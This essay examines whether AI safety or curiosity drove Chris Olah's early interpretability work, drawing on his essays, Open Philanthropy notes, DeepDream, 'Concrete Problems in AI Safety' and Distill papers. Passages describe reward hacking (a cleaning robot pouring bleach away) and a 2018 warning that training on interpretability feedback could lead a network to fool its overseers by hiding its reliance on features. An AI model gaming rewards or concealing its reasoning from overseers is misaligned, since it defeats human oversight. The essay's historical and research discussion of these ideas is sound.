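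Olah stated his purpose more explicitly in *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015), published on 16 January 2015. He wrote that visualising complicated data was interesting in itself, but that his "real goal" was to understand machine learning, and specifically how deep networks work internally.

A layer with hundreds of neurons describes each input with hundreds of numbers, and nobody can picture a space with hundreds of dimensions. Olah therefore used methods that arrange the data on a flat page. One of them, t-SNE, is designed to keep points close together if they were close in the original space. He applied it to a Google network that translated English into French, at the point when the network had processed an English sentence but not yet started the French one. He and his colleagues were surprised that the sentences were grouped mostly by their first word. Some possible explanations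 were dull, such as that the network was working on the first word of the translation at that point. But Olah thought there must be many surprises like this that people missed because looking was inconvenient.

Olah thought that pictures of a network's representations taught people as much about the data as about the network, and perhaps more. He compared making them to looking through a telescope. We learn something about a telescope by seeing how it magnifies the sky, he wrote, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". The telescope is the network, and the stars are the data, such as Wikipedia, the English language, or collisions in a particle accelerator. Someone who feared what neural networks might do would care mostly about the networks themselves.

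His treatment of gender shows the same interest. Networks that process language represent each word as a point, and subtracting the point for "woman" from the point for "man" gives a direction that Olah called masculine. The words furthest in that direction were about the military, leadership and sport, and those furthest in the opposite direction were about pregnancy, romance, healthcare and entertainment. In 2015 Olah saw this as a reflection of culture and hoped the technique would be useful to sociologists. Many researchers would see it as a sign of a biased system, and by 2018 Olah and his co-authors were giving the detection of bias as a reason for interpretability.

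The essay ends by looking ahead to more powerful AI. Olah expected computers to start understanding kinds of data that people can't, and saw a choice between using them to help people understand that data too and surrendering whole areas to machines. He thought good interfaces could decide whether AI became "a black box or a cognitive tool that extends the human mind". He was describing a loss of human understanding and didn't suggest that the machines would do any damage, though the passage can sound like a warning about losing control when read with his later career in mind. He credited Nielsen with a strong influence on this line of thought, along with Nielsen's notes on Bret Victor, a designer who argues that people can build tools to think new thoughts. That tradition is different from the one concerned with extinction. He didn't thank Amodei or Steinhardt this time, although he didn't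 claim that his list was complete.

Another 2015 essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, explored the connection between neural networks and a style of programming built on combining functions. Olah later wrote in *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an online discussion of a post based on his first essay, that after a decade of trying he hadn't made much progress with topology.

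The essays are fairly good evidence that curiosity was a large part of his motivation. He published them on his own blog, where no reviewer could object to a paragraph about risk, and he digressed there about unthinkable thoughts and the senses that humans lack. But if he worried about AI catastrophe, he had some reason not to say so. He had no degree and was looking for a place in a field that mostly didn't discuss the subject, and many people in the field would get to know him through essays like these.

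### What did Olah and his friends tell Open Philanthropy?

Two months after the second essay, Olah was talking to Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in AI risk. Its 16-page notes, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), cover discussions with Karnofsky on 21 March and 28 April. Amodei was by then a research scientist at a lab of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and Steinhardt was a PhD student. The notes list both as scientific advisors to Open Philanthropy but give only a website for Olah.

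That difference may not mean much, because Open Philanthropy was not very careful with its labels. Its online entry for the same notes (Open Philanthropy, 2015) gives the title to Amodei but not to Steinhardt. But neither version lists a formal role for Olah there.

Most of the notes are an introduction to machine learning for an intelligent outsider, covering what a neural network is, what the technology had achieved and which jobs it might automate. The part about Olah's own work says that he had been in the field for two to two and a half years, which means that he started between about September 2012 and April 2013. It describes three projects:

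- He had studied how a small network's performance changes with its "hyperparameters", the settings that people choose before training, such as the number of layers.
- He had visualised networks "in order to understand what they do internally", first with very small ones and then, at Google, with larger ones such as a translation model.
- "Recently" he had been working on dynamic networks, whose structure changes depending on the input.

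The only purpose given for the visualisation work is understanding. The last project, dynamic networks, was an attempt to build a new kind of model and had little to do with understanding how existing ones work. If Olah had chosen interpretability as his way of preventing a catastrophe, it would be slightly odd for him to have been working on something else in the spring of 2015. This isn't decisive, since he was an intern and may not have chosen the project.

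Transparency first comes up in a general passage about the aims of machine learning. Most methods concentrate on accuracy, according to the notes, and only limited work goes into four other goals. Resource efficiency includes using less memory. Fairness includes ensuring that a loan approval system isn't implicitly racist. Calibration means that a system that is 70% confident should be right about 70% of the time. Transparency means making it possible for "the programmer to understand reasoning behind predictions". All four are described as harder than accuracy because they depend on a model's predictions as a whole and can't be measured one prediction at a time. There is no mention of danger, and transparency gets no more space than resource efficiency.

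Later, "transparent/robust AI" appears in a list of 22 areas, including online dating, where the next five years might bring interesting progress. The entry specifies AI "of the sort that some Future of Life Institute grantees are working on". The institute was a volunteer organisation concerned with existential risks, and according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), it was then concentrating on the risks of human-level AI. Elon Musk had just given it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). So at least one person involved in the conversations or the notes connected transparency with research funded by people worried about extinction.

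Open Philanthropy's notes mention AI risk in the part about what a philanthropist could do, which lists four areas that industry might neglect. The first three are government operations, technology for the developing world, and automating the jobs of lawyers and doctors quickly enough to limit inequality. The fourth reads, in full, "Work aimed at reducing possible risks of artificial intelligence."

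The passage just below this best supports a safety motive. It says that it seems more important to make the field think about its social impact than to speed up progress, and to make sure that important problems get enough attention. Its first example is "Transparent AI", followed by AI's possible social impacts and work on turning research into useful products. So by the end of April 2015, someone in Olah's circle was telling a funder that transparency mattered for reasons beyond better models. The passage doesn't say what those reasons were, and they could have been concerns about fairness or engineering safety as easily as about catastrophe.

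We can't tell who that someone was, because the notes mostly merge the three speakers' remarks and Open Philanthropy's staff chose the wording. We can only guess that Olah made the remarks on transparency, since he was the one visualising networks, and that one of the two advisors made the remark on AI risk. It's also unclear from the notes whether all three men spoke on both dates, so they don't prove that Olah was there when AI risk came up, though he very probably knew that it had.

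Only one later section gives their opinions separately, and it covers problems in how the research community works. Steinhardt complained that reviewers reward small, safe advances and that researchers have to publish too many papers. Amodei compared the field with biology, which he thought was worse. Olah said that people had too little incentive to explain things well, and that papers often left out details others would need to repeat the work. He also worried that research might become "less transparent" because companies were hiring so many academics. He was talking about companies that don't publish their work, so the quote isn't evidence that he was campaigning for transparent AI.

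None of the three mentioned AI risk in this section, but they had been asked about something else, so the omission is hardly evidence against a safety motive for any of them. The section contains the only opinions in the notes that are certainly Olah's. They match what he did next fairly well, since two years later he co-founded Distill, a journal devoted to clear explanation.

The setting also makes the conversations weaker evidence that AI safety motivated Olah's work. Open Philanthropy presented them as part of an investigation of machine learning in general, and asked about goals that industry was neglecting. If a foundation asked a friendly expert that question, the expert might well mention AI risk without having built a career around it. The notes contain nothing about whether this contact influenced Olah's thinking.

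### DeepDream

Within weeks of the second conversation, Olah had dropped his other projects for work begun by Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich. Mordvintsev had become obsessed with what happens in a network's hidden layers, and he pursued it in the time Google allowed its engineers for side projects. His official job was on a team called SafeSearch, where "safe" refers to keeping pornography and spam out of search results. According to Miller in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015 and thought he had heard an intruder. He found that he hadn't, and sat down to write a program that had just come to him. By two in the morning he had a picture of a cat with extra eyes and parts of dogs growing out of it.

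The program runs a photograph through a trained network up to a chosen layer, then changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one. The layer then responds to the bird more strongly, and after many repetitions a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments, while later ones add whole animals and buildings. Many dogs appeared in the images because the network Mordvintsev used had been trained on many pictures of dogs.

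Olah recalled hearing Mordvintsev give a talk about this and finding it "electrifyingly exciting". On 18 June he, Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, another Google engineer, presented the images on Google's research blog. They began by saying that people understood surprisingly little about why some models work and others don't, so they would look at some simple ways of "peeking inside". They ended by saying that the technique helps people understand how networks classify images, improve their design, and check what they have learned. They also wondered whether artists might use it, and whether it might shed light on where creativity comes from.

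Checking what a network has learned is the use of visualisation closest to safety. When the three engineers at Google generated images of what one network took to be a dumbbell, every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached, perhaps because the network had never seen one without an arm. They wrote that visualisation could help people correct such "training mishaps". The example would also have suited an argument about safety, since the same fault would matter a great deal in a medical scanner. But the engineers used it to make a point about training, and mentioned no application in which a mistake could hurt anyone.

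*DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), published with the code two weeks later, again described it as a tool for understanding how networks work and what each layer has learned, and added that it had also produced some beautiful art. Both posts are weaker evidence about Olah than his own essays, because they had three authors and appeared on a company blog, where a discussion of human extinction would have been surprising. But his decision to drop everything else is also some evidence, and as he remembered it, the mystery attracted him.

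### Were there other early signs of interest in AI risk?

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The letter gave people in machine learning an obvious chance to show concern about advanced AI, and more than 8,000 people have signed it since. If Olah is among them, that would show some sympathy, but he may have signed after 2015, and the wording is mild enough that someone who only wanted more reliable software could have signed too.

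The other event was a dinner in August 2015 where the idea of OpenAI took shape. Greg Brockman, later one of its founders, wrote that Musk and Sam Altman came with a clear vision of "building safe AI" for the benefit of humanity. He named four of the people present, including himself, and mentioned "a handful of others". Olah may have been one of those others. If he was, people planning an organisation around safe AI wanted him there ten months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. That would be a better sign of early interest in safety than anything in his essays.

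He also remembered trying to talk about effective altruism with colleagues at Google, who he thought "were just confused" by him. He gave no date for this, and he could have been interested in effective altruism without being interested in AI risk.

In the dated documents described here, Olah never says in his own name that he was worried about accidents or catastrophes caused by AI. The earliest document about such risks found so far with his name on it is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, more than two years after he began publishing on what happens inside neural networks. An older email or forum comment in which he expresses that worry could still turn up.

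## What does co-writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" show?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors: Dario Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. Olah is listed second, and a note on the first page marks him and Amodei as equal contributors. The paper is good evidence that Olah cared about AI safety by June 2016, but much weaker evidence about why he had started looking inside neural networks roughly three years earlier.

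### The paper and Google's announcement

Accidents, as Amodei and colleagues use the term, may happen when designers give a system the wrong objective function, are careless about how it learns, or make some other implementation mistake. An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. The paper focuses particularly on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, because such a system can do damage while it learns.

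It sets out five research problems, mostly using the cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects.* If the robot's objective covers only moving a box across a room, it may break whatever is in the way.
- *Reward hacking.* If designers measure cleaning by how much bleach the robot gets through, it may pour the bleach down the drain.
- *Scalable oversight.* People can't check every action, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw out a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
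- *Safe exploration.* The robot has to try new things in order to learn, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* A robot that learned its job in a factory may use dangerously harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

For each problem, the paper reviews earlier work and suggests experiments, but it reports no new results.

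Olah also wrote Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), on the company's research blog. He complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and called for grounding the concerns in real machine learning research. He presented the paper's five problems as long-term research questions, "minor issues today" but important for future systems.

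In the first remark, Olah was criticising how people had discussed the risks, not denying that there were any, though it could be read as dismissing people who worried about superintelligence. The second remark suggests that he was thinking beyond the products of 2016, because someone who only wanted those products to be reliable would have little reason to pick problems they thought were minor in them. I wouldn't put much weight on a company blog post, though.

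Google had its own reasons to call the faults in its current technology minor. The phrase "future systems" could refer to household robots just as easily as to systems capable of ending civilisation.

### Evidence of an early commitment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out the year before *Feature Visualization* and nearly four years before *Zoom In*. So Olah was interested in AI safety before the circuits work made his name and before he co-founded Anthropic, when he was still mostly known for blog posts and DeepDream images.

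He also took up the subject when many researchers didn't want to discuss it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, a leading researcher then at Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term problems to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

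Olah remembers working to change this. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic released years later, he called the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from different institutions. He recalled a long period of talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. People don't usually go to that much trouble for a paper they have only signed as a favour. The recollection is late, and it comes from a company with a stake in its founders' safety credentials, but Olah wasn't simply flattering his younger self: he added that the five problems were "not really the right problems". (Amodei's version of the paper's origin is less grand. He said he had been procrastinating on some other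 project, and had forgotten what it was.)

The commitment may have demanded less of Olah than this suggests, because he and his co-authors had designed the paper to be easy to accept. Two months after it came out, in the interview that Conn introduced, Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that the reaction had been "extremely positive". Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Olah couldn't have been sure the paper would be well received, but after 20 conversations with colleagues he must have had some idea.

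Friendship could also explain part of his involvement. In the conversation that Anthropic released, Olah recalled meeting Amodei when he was 19 and later sitting at the next desk to him at Google Brain. Karnofsky (2016) wrote when the paper appeared that four of its six authors were also friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. A friend's enthusiasm might persuade someone to add a few paragraphs to a paper, but it is less likely to explain an equal share of the work, the announcement and the lobbying, unless the friend had also persuaded him that the subject mattered.

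Amodei gave more direct evidence in a July 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), four months before *Feature Visualization* came out. He said that he, Olah and the other authors "had all thought a little bit about this problem" before they decided to write their ideas down. Later, while listing places to work on AI, he mentioned that Olah, at Google Brain, "thinks about safety". Amodei knew Olah well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

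But "a little bit" is modest, and it doesn't show when Olah's thinking began. Two of his co-authors, Steinhardt and Christiano, had already published informal posts about AI safety in 2015, and Amodei and colleagues credit these as inspiration for parts of the paper. The paper cites nothing similar by Olah.

### What the paper says about interpretability

Interpretability isn't one of the paper's five problems. The word "transparency" appears in three places, and in two of them it refers to how a robot behaves, not to looking inside a network. In the part about side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider encouraging a robot to act so that an observer can easily work out its goal. In the part about oversight, they suggest that a suitable reward would encourage a robot to be open with its supervisor and not hide a mess under the rug.

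The third mention comes near the end, in a list headed "Related Problems in Safety", between entries on the misuse of AI and on its economic consequences. The entry consists of one question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", and four citations. Two of them are to Olah's own work, his January 2015 essay *Visualizing Representations* and the Google post about DeepDream.

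By June 2016, Olah had co-written a paper that classed his interpretability work as related to safety, which is a real and early link between the two. But the paper lists privacy, fairness and policy under the same heading, so the heading is loose. When Olah wrote *Visualizing Representations* 17 months earlier, he compared a neural network to a telescope and was excited about what it could show. The later citation under "safety" doesn't change why he wrote the essay.

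The lack of anything more is better evidence against the idea that safety came first. For reward hacking alone, the paper lists ten possible remedies, from capping the reward to planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" that reveal when a system is cheating. None of them involves a person examining what the network has learned, although that would be an obvious way to find out whether a robot was tracking dirt or only what its camera could see. If Olah had taken up interpretability as a way to make AI safe, he could have explained the idea here. He had an equal share in the paper, its readers expected to hear about safety, and DeepDream had made his kind of work popular. The omission is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of any mention of safety in *Zoom In*, whose readers might have found the subject embarrassing.

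The authors may have left interpretability off the list for reasons compatible with a safety motivation. The five problems are ways a system can go wrong, whereas interpretability is a way to notice that it has, so it would have been an odd sixth problem, though it could have been included among the remedies. The authors were also looking for problems that other researchers would agree on, which may not have been the ones they cared about most. Olah's later view that they had picked the wrong problems fits this explanation, though he could also have changed his mind.

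A year later, Wiblin asked Amodei which important problems the paper had left out, and Amodei first named transparency. He said that Olah was very excited about the area and that DeepDream "was initially a transparency technique". This describes DeepDream as a way to understand networks, but it doesn't imply that anyone made it to prevent accidents. Amodei did give a safety reason for studying transparency, which was that a system might do the right thing for the wrong reasons, and then do the wrong thing in other circumstances.

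Amodei was much less sure how the research would help in practice. He pointed out that a network has more units than a person can read, so even a complete understanding of each one would have to be turned into something useful, such as a way to correct bad behaviour. "I don't know yet how that's going to happen," he said, and he didn't know whether it was possible, though he thought the research was urgent. Few people had worked more closely with Olah on safety. If Amodei had no clear account in 2017 of how interpretability would make AI safer, it seems a little less likely that Olah had a convincing one in 2013. Olah may have had one that Amodei didn't accept or had forgotten, but Olah didn't put it in his early essays.

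Of the paper's six co-authors, Olah is the only one known mainly for interpretability. On his website he describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks, and Amodei, in a later essay, names him as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme for opening the black box. By 2016 Amodei had been working on speech recognition and Schulman on reinforcement learning, while Christiano was writing about how to control AI systems and Steinhardt was studying how to estimate a system's errors without labelled data. Those four evidently cared about accidents, but that didn't lead them to study neurons. Researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus, meanwhile, had studied neurons without mentioning accidents. Neither interest seems to have predicted the other well at the time, so it is risky to infer that one caused the other in Olah's case.

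None of Olah's five co-authors on the circuits paper *Zoom In* helped write the 2016 paper, and neither did Alexander Mordvintsev, who started DeepDream. Its acknowledgements thank 29 people by name for feedback or discussions, but none of these six. They may have cared a great deal about safety, but evidence of that would have to come from other sources.

### Present-day accidents and distant ones

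"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" most clearly shows concern about accident risk. Whether it also shows concern about catastrophic risk depends on how its authors thought the cleaning robot example related to superintelligence. Amodei explained his view of this in several interviews.

He told Baum in the interview that his interest in safety had grown out of ordinary failures. For example, a speech recogniser trained on American speakers could do almost as well as a person, but perform terribly on unfamiliar accents. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than humans and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study failures that researchers could test. He thought the two concerns were connected, and said that an AI system more powerful than humans with the problems described in the paper would lead to the kind of scenario Bostrom had in mind.

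He told Wiblin that a "thread" ran from long-term to short-term problems, and used distributional shift to illustrate it. His short-term example was Google's photo software, which had labelled a Black person as a gorilla, partly because most of the people in its training photos were white. His long-term example was an artificial general intelligence that trained in a simulation and then unintentionally broke things in the real world. Nobody could yet build such a system to experiment on, so he proposed studying the same fault in existing systems and updating the methods as the technology improved. He said he could see no reason in principle why such an AI couldn't destroy humanity, but he rejected the view that this was the likely outcome.

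Krakovna (2016) read the paper in much the same way. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, she told readers of the Future of Life Institute's website that the problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She had given the authors detailed feedback on the paper, so she probably knew what they intended.

This overlap helped the authors build a consensus, but it makes their motives harder to tell apart. Olah's choice of collaborators and his description of the problems as long-term are some evidence that he worried about more than ordinary failures. But it was his friend Amodei who talked about the destruction of humanity, and that doesn't show that Olah feared it too.

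The overlap also means that Olah could have acquired a safety motive without changing his research. According to the notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei believed that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone who ignored the long term. He wanted more of it in several areas, including transparency. He expected companies to invest too little in transparency because its long-term benefits were greater than its short-term ones. On that view, someone who had been making pictures of neurons out of curiosity could continue the same work after deciding that it might also prevent a disaster.

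### Why the paper answers one question better than the other

The same fact can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. The rough figures below illustrate this, but nobody has measured any of them.

Before hearing about the paper, a reader might think there was a 30% chance that Olah cared about AI safety by June 2016. The reader might also think that a researcher in his position had a 20% chance of co-writing such a paper if he cared about safety, and a 1% chance if he didn't. On those estimates, out of 1,000 such researchers, 300 would care about safety, and 60 of them would co-write the paper. Of the 700 who didn't care, 7 would co-write it. So 60 of the 67 co-writers would care about safety, and the reader should now be about 90% confident that Olah did.

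The answer depends heavily on the 1% figure. Olah was friends with Amodei, so he might have had a 5% chance of co-writing the paper even if he didn't care about safety. In that case, there would be 35 indifferent co-writers instead of 7, and the answer would drop to about 63%. But Olah did an equal share of the work and tried to win over colleagues, which are reasons to prefer a figure nearer to 1%.

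Olah may have started interpretability research because of safety, or he may have started out of curiosity and come to care about safety by 2016. Suppose a reader gives the first account a 30% chance and the second 70%, leaving aside the possibility that he never cared about safety. The chance of co-writing the paper might be 20% on the first account and 15% on the second, because a more recent convert might be less committed. Out of 1,000 researchers, 60 of the 300 who started because of safety would co-write it, and so would 105 of the 700 who started out of curiosity. Co-writing the paper therefore raises the chance that Olah started because of safety only from 30% to about 36%.

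| Question | Chance of co-writing if yes | Chance of co-writing if no | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Olah care about safety by June 2016? | 20% | 1% | 30% | about 90% |
| Did he begin interpretability because of safety, rather than from curiosity? | 20% | 15% | 30% | about 36% |

The two accounts of how Olah began differ on what he was thinking about around 2013, and co-writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 does little to decide between them. Someone who cared about safety is 20 times as likely to have co-written the paper as someone who didn't, but on both accounts Olah cared about safety by then. Either history could have led him to work with Amodei, so the paper is only a third more likely on one account than on the other.

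The little space the paper gives to interpretability could even outweigh the evidence from Olah's co-writing it. Suppose an author who had begun interpretability for safety would have a 50% chance of giving it so little space, and one who had begun from curiosity an 80% chance. The 60 safety-first co-writers then shrink to 30 and the 105 curious ones to 84, so the chance that Olah started with safety falls to about 26%, slightly below where the reader began. Someone who thinks the omission only reflects how the authors organised their list would use the same percentage for both groups and stay at 36%.

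## What reasons did the founding interpretability papers give?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah co-wrote, listed the question of what machine learning systems are doing as "related" to safety, without elaborating. Over the next five years, he and his colleagues published the articles that turned the study of single neurons into circuits research. These articles had plenty of space to explain how the research might make AI safer, but mostly didn't. The clearest safety argument in their Distill articles comes late in a 2018 article about user interfaces. Safety didn't become the opening reason for the research until a December 2021 paper from Anthropic.

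### What were the pictures of neurons for?

*Feature Visualization*, from November 2017, is mostly a guide to technique. A single image generated for a neuron may show only one of the things the neuron responds to, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and added a term to the calculation that pushed them to differ. One neuron had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but the extra images suggested that it mostly responded to fur. Real photographs that activated it included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog.

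*Feature Visualization* began with "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans". It said the field had formed in response to "these concerns", but didn't say what the concerns were. It ended with the hope that the technique, combined with others, would "empower humans to understand these systems". Google's announcement of the paper appealed to curiosity, and opened by asking whether readers had ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks.

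The article could easily have brought up safety when it discussed adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. They are a major concern for people who want reliable networks. The article says that the noise its method produces without constraints is closely related to adversarial examples. It calls them interesting, but treats them as an obstacle to good pictures that researchers had to "somehow move past". It also thanks Amodei in a list of 17 people who offered comments, thoughts and support, but this doesn't show whether safety was a motive.

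### Training a network to decide "for the right reasons"

Four months later, Olah and his co-authors combined feature visualization with other methods in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They put a picture next to each neuron's activation, so that a user would see floppy ears instead of only a number. They estimated how much each detector had contributed to an answer such as "labrador retriever". They also grouped neurons that tended to fire together, because each photograph would otherwise come with tens of thousands of pictures, more than anyone can look through.

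The reasons in the article's opening (confidence, detecting bias and curiosity) would all apply to an already trained network. A much later part, about other interfaces that people might build, contains an argument about training itself.

Most networks are trained on goals that are easy to write down, such as labelling photographs correctly, but many things people want from AI are hard to define mathematically. One promising approach is to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and the article cites a 2017 paper on this by Christiano, Amodei and others. People can only judge what they notice, though. A system might discriminate in a way that is too subtle to see in any one decision, or make decisions in a way that would cause trouble only in situations that never come up during training.

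Olah and his co-authors suggested letting people give feedback on how the network reached its decision as well as on the decision itself. They hoped that networks would then make the right decisions "for the right reasons". Training on such feedback is technically possible because nearly all their methods were differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in a weight would change what the interface displays. Suppose the display shows a network recognising labradors largely by the lawns they stand on. A person could penalise this, and training could adjust the weights until the lawn no longer appeared in the explanation.

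They immediately added a warning that "this may lead to the model fooling us". Training of this kind pushes a network towards whatever weights make the display look good. The labrador network might really stop relying on the lawn, or it might go on relying on it in some way that the display misses, perhaps by spreading the information thinly over many neurons. It wouldn't have to intend any deception for this to happen. A footnote says that people had occasionally discussed related ideas under the name "cognitive steganography". (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.)

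Olah and his co-authors gave two reasons why people would need to be able to trust their interfaces. The stakes can be high, "as in safety and fairness", and training on interpretability feedback puts the methods "in the middle of an adversarial setting". The second reason is more specific than saying that explanations help people trust AI. Once explanations become part of training, the process favours networks whose explanations please people, so a method that works well on ordinary networks might fail on these. By contrast, a hospital that examines a finished scanner before buying it doesn't change the scanner. The explanation may still be wrong, but nothing has been pushing it to be wrong in a reassuring direction.

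The 2018 article makes an argument about accident risk. It proposes something close to having humans inspect the network, which *Concrete Problems* had left out of its remedies for reward hacking, and gives a reason why this might not work.

So by March 2018, Olah had at least one definite idea about how interpretability could make AI safer. The idea may have been quite new, since Amodei had said the previous July that he didn't yet know how understanding neurons would lead to anything useful. The acknowledgements thank six people for conversations "on the relationship of interpretability to safety": Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Amodei and Christiano. Dewey and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Olah wrote the article's text with Arvind Satyanarayan, so he had presumably thought about how interpretability related to safety.

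It is harder to tell whether they were also thinking about catastrophe. They concluded that interpretability could support "meaningful human oversight" and help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". In 2018, it was mainly people worried about advanced AI who used the word "aligned", and some of the six certainly had that worry. But the examples in the passage are discrimination and the difficulty of defining interesting art.

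The argument about training takes up one paragraph of a long article and appears there as one of several things that someone might try. It probably wasn't the reason the project started either. According to the note on contributions, the work grew out of interfaces that Mordvintsev built in 2015 and Olah generalised in early 2017. In Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan ended by looking forward to a "deeper human understanding of neural networks".

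### Whales, baseballs and a new natural science

A year later, the group's next large article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), returned to plainer reasons. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded how one layer responded to a random patch of each. They arranged the records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and generated a picture from the average of each cell. Together, the pictures form an atlas of what the layer can recognise. Animal heads fill one corner, and elsewhere sandy ground blends into beaches and then into water.

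The atlas also revealed mistakes that the researchers could exploit. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled it a great white shark. They tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and the network gave the intended wrong label about 40% of the time.

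Carter and colleagues opened with what they called the natural question of what these networks have learned that lets them classify images so well, though they could have used the whale example to introduce safety. Only in the conclusion did they write that this sort of understanding can build confidence in a model and show where it "isn't doing what we want", which is a concern of engineering safety, although they didn't use the term. They gave more space to creative tools, including a paint program in which an artist could dip a brush into "tree" instead of green. In Google's announcement, Carter (2019) mentioned that people were using image networks for everything from tagging photos to autonomous driving, but described the networks' workings only as "a bit of a mystery".

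In *Zoom In*, which followed in March 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that neural networks could be the subject of a new kind of science. Their main comparison was with the microscope, which made cells visible and led to cell biology, a field whose objects and questions differed from those of zoology. They thought pictures of neurons might have brought machine learning to a similar, if more modest, turning point. They proposed seriously studying single neurons, and even single weights, and spending thousands of hours tracing the connections.

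Olah and colleagues modelled their three central claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology. The third, which they called "horribly wrong", was that cells form rather as crystals do. They thought it was useful to state a strong claim even if it might also prove wrong.

The first claim in "Zoom In" is that *features* are the basic units of neural networks, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron. The paper's most detailed evidence is seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. For example, images generated to excite these neurons contain curves, and as a researcher rotates a photograph, one curve neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. The researchers also built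 a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

The second claim is that weights connect features into *circuits* that people can also understand. "Zoom In" reports a serious obstacle to understanding them. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, perhaps because this saves neurons and the network rarely needs to tell cars from dogs in the same place. "Zoom In" calls this *superposition*. It makes weights hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

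The third claim, *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. Several image networks with different designs had curve detectors and neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse detail. If universality is true, researchers might draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it's mostly false, they would have to study a few models "of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year.

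That last phrase is the closest the article comes to giving a reason outside science, since it implies that some models matter more than others because of what they do to people. Otherwise, the case depends almost entirely on whether the claims are true and interesting. Olah and colleagues complained that people tended to judge interpretability methods by whether they were useful instead of whether they taught anyone something true. They wanted falsifiable statements, such as a prediction of what will change when a researcher who understands a circuit edits its weights. A safety researcher would want the same thing, but the article doesn't use that as an argument.

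The shorter articles that followed gave similar reasons. Distill's page for the Circuits series noted that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to work through, and asked what would happen if people tried to do so. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expanded on a claim that *Zoom In* had made briefly. They wrote that the dispute over meaningful neurons "really matters" because, if all neurons and circuits were meaningful, people might be able to reverse engineer entire networks. They treated that as a goal that needed no further justification.

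Cammarata and colleagues came closer to discussing safety. They noticed that tiny changes to a curve could greatly change a neuron's response, and hoped that studying this in the early layers might help researchers make neurons more robust, or even protect whole models from attack. This was a brief speculation about engineering safety within a discussion of drawings. The subtitle of the later *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the paper's aim as reverse engineering an algorithm from the weights and rebuilding it from scratch.

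### Why "mechanistic"?

The name "mechanistic interpretability" came out of a disagreement about method, not a split between a safety programme and the rest of the field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah introduced it to distinguish circuit analysis from the saliency maps that then dominated computer vision. The full phrase doesn't occur in *Zoom In*, although the note on contributions refers to "mechanistic implementations of neurons" and says that Olah began trying to understand them in 2018.

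For the doctored whale, a saliency map might highlight the baseball. A mechanistic explanation has to describe how the baseball leads to the wrong answer. Here, one detector responds to both red stitching and a shark's mouth, and positive weights run from it to "great white shark". The explanation also has to describe how the earlier layers build the detector.

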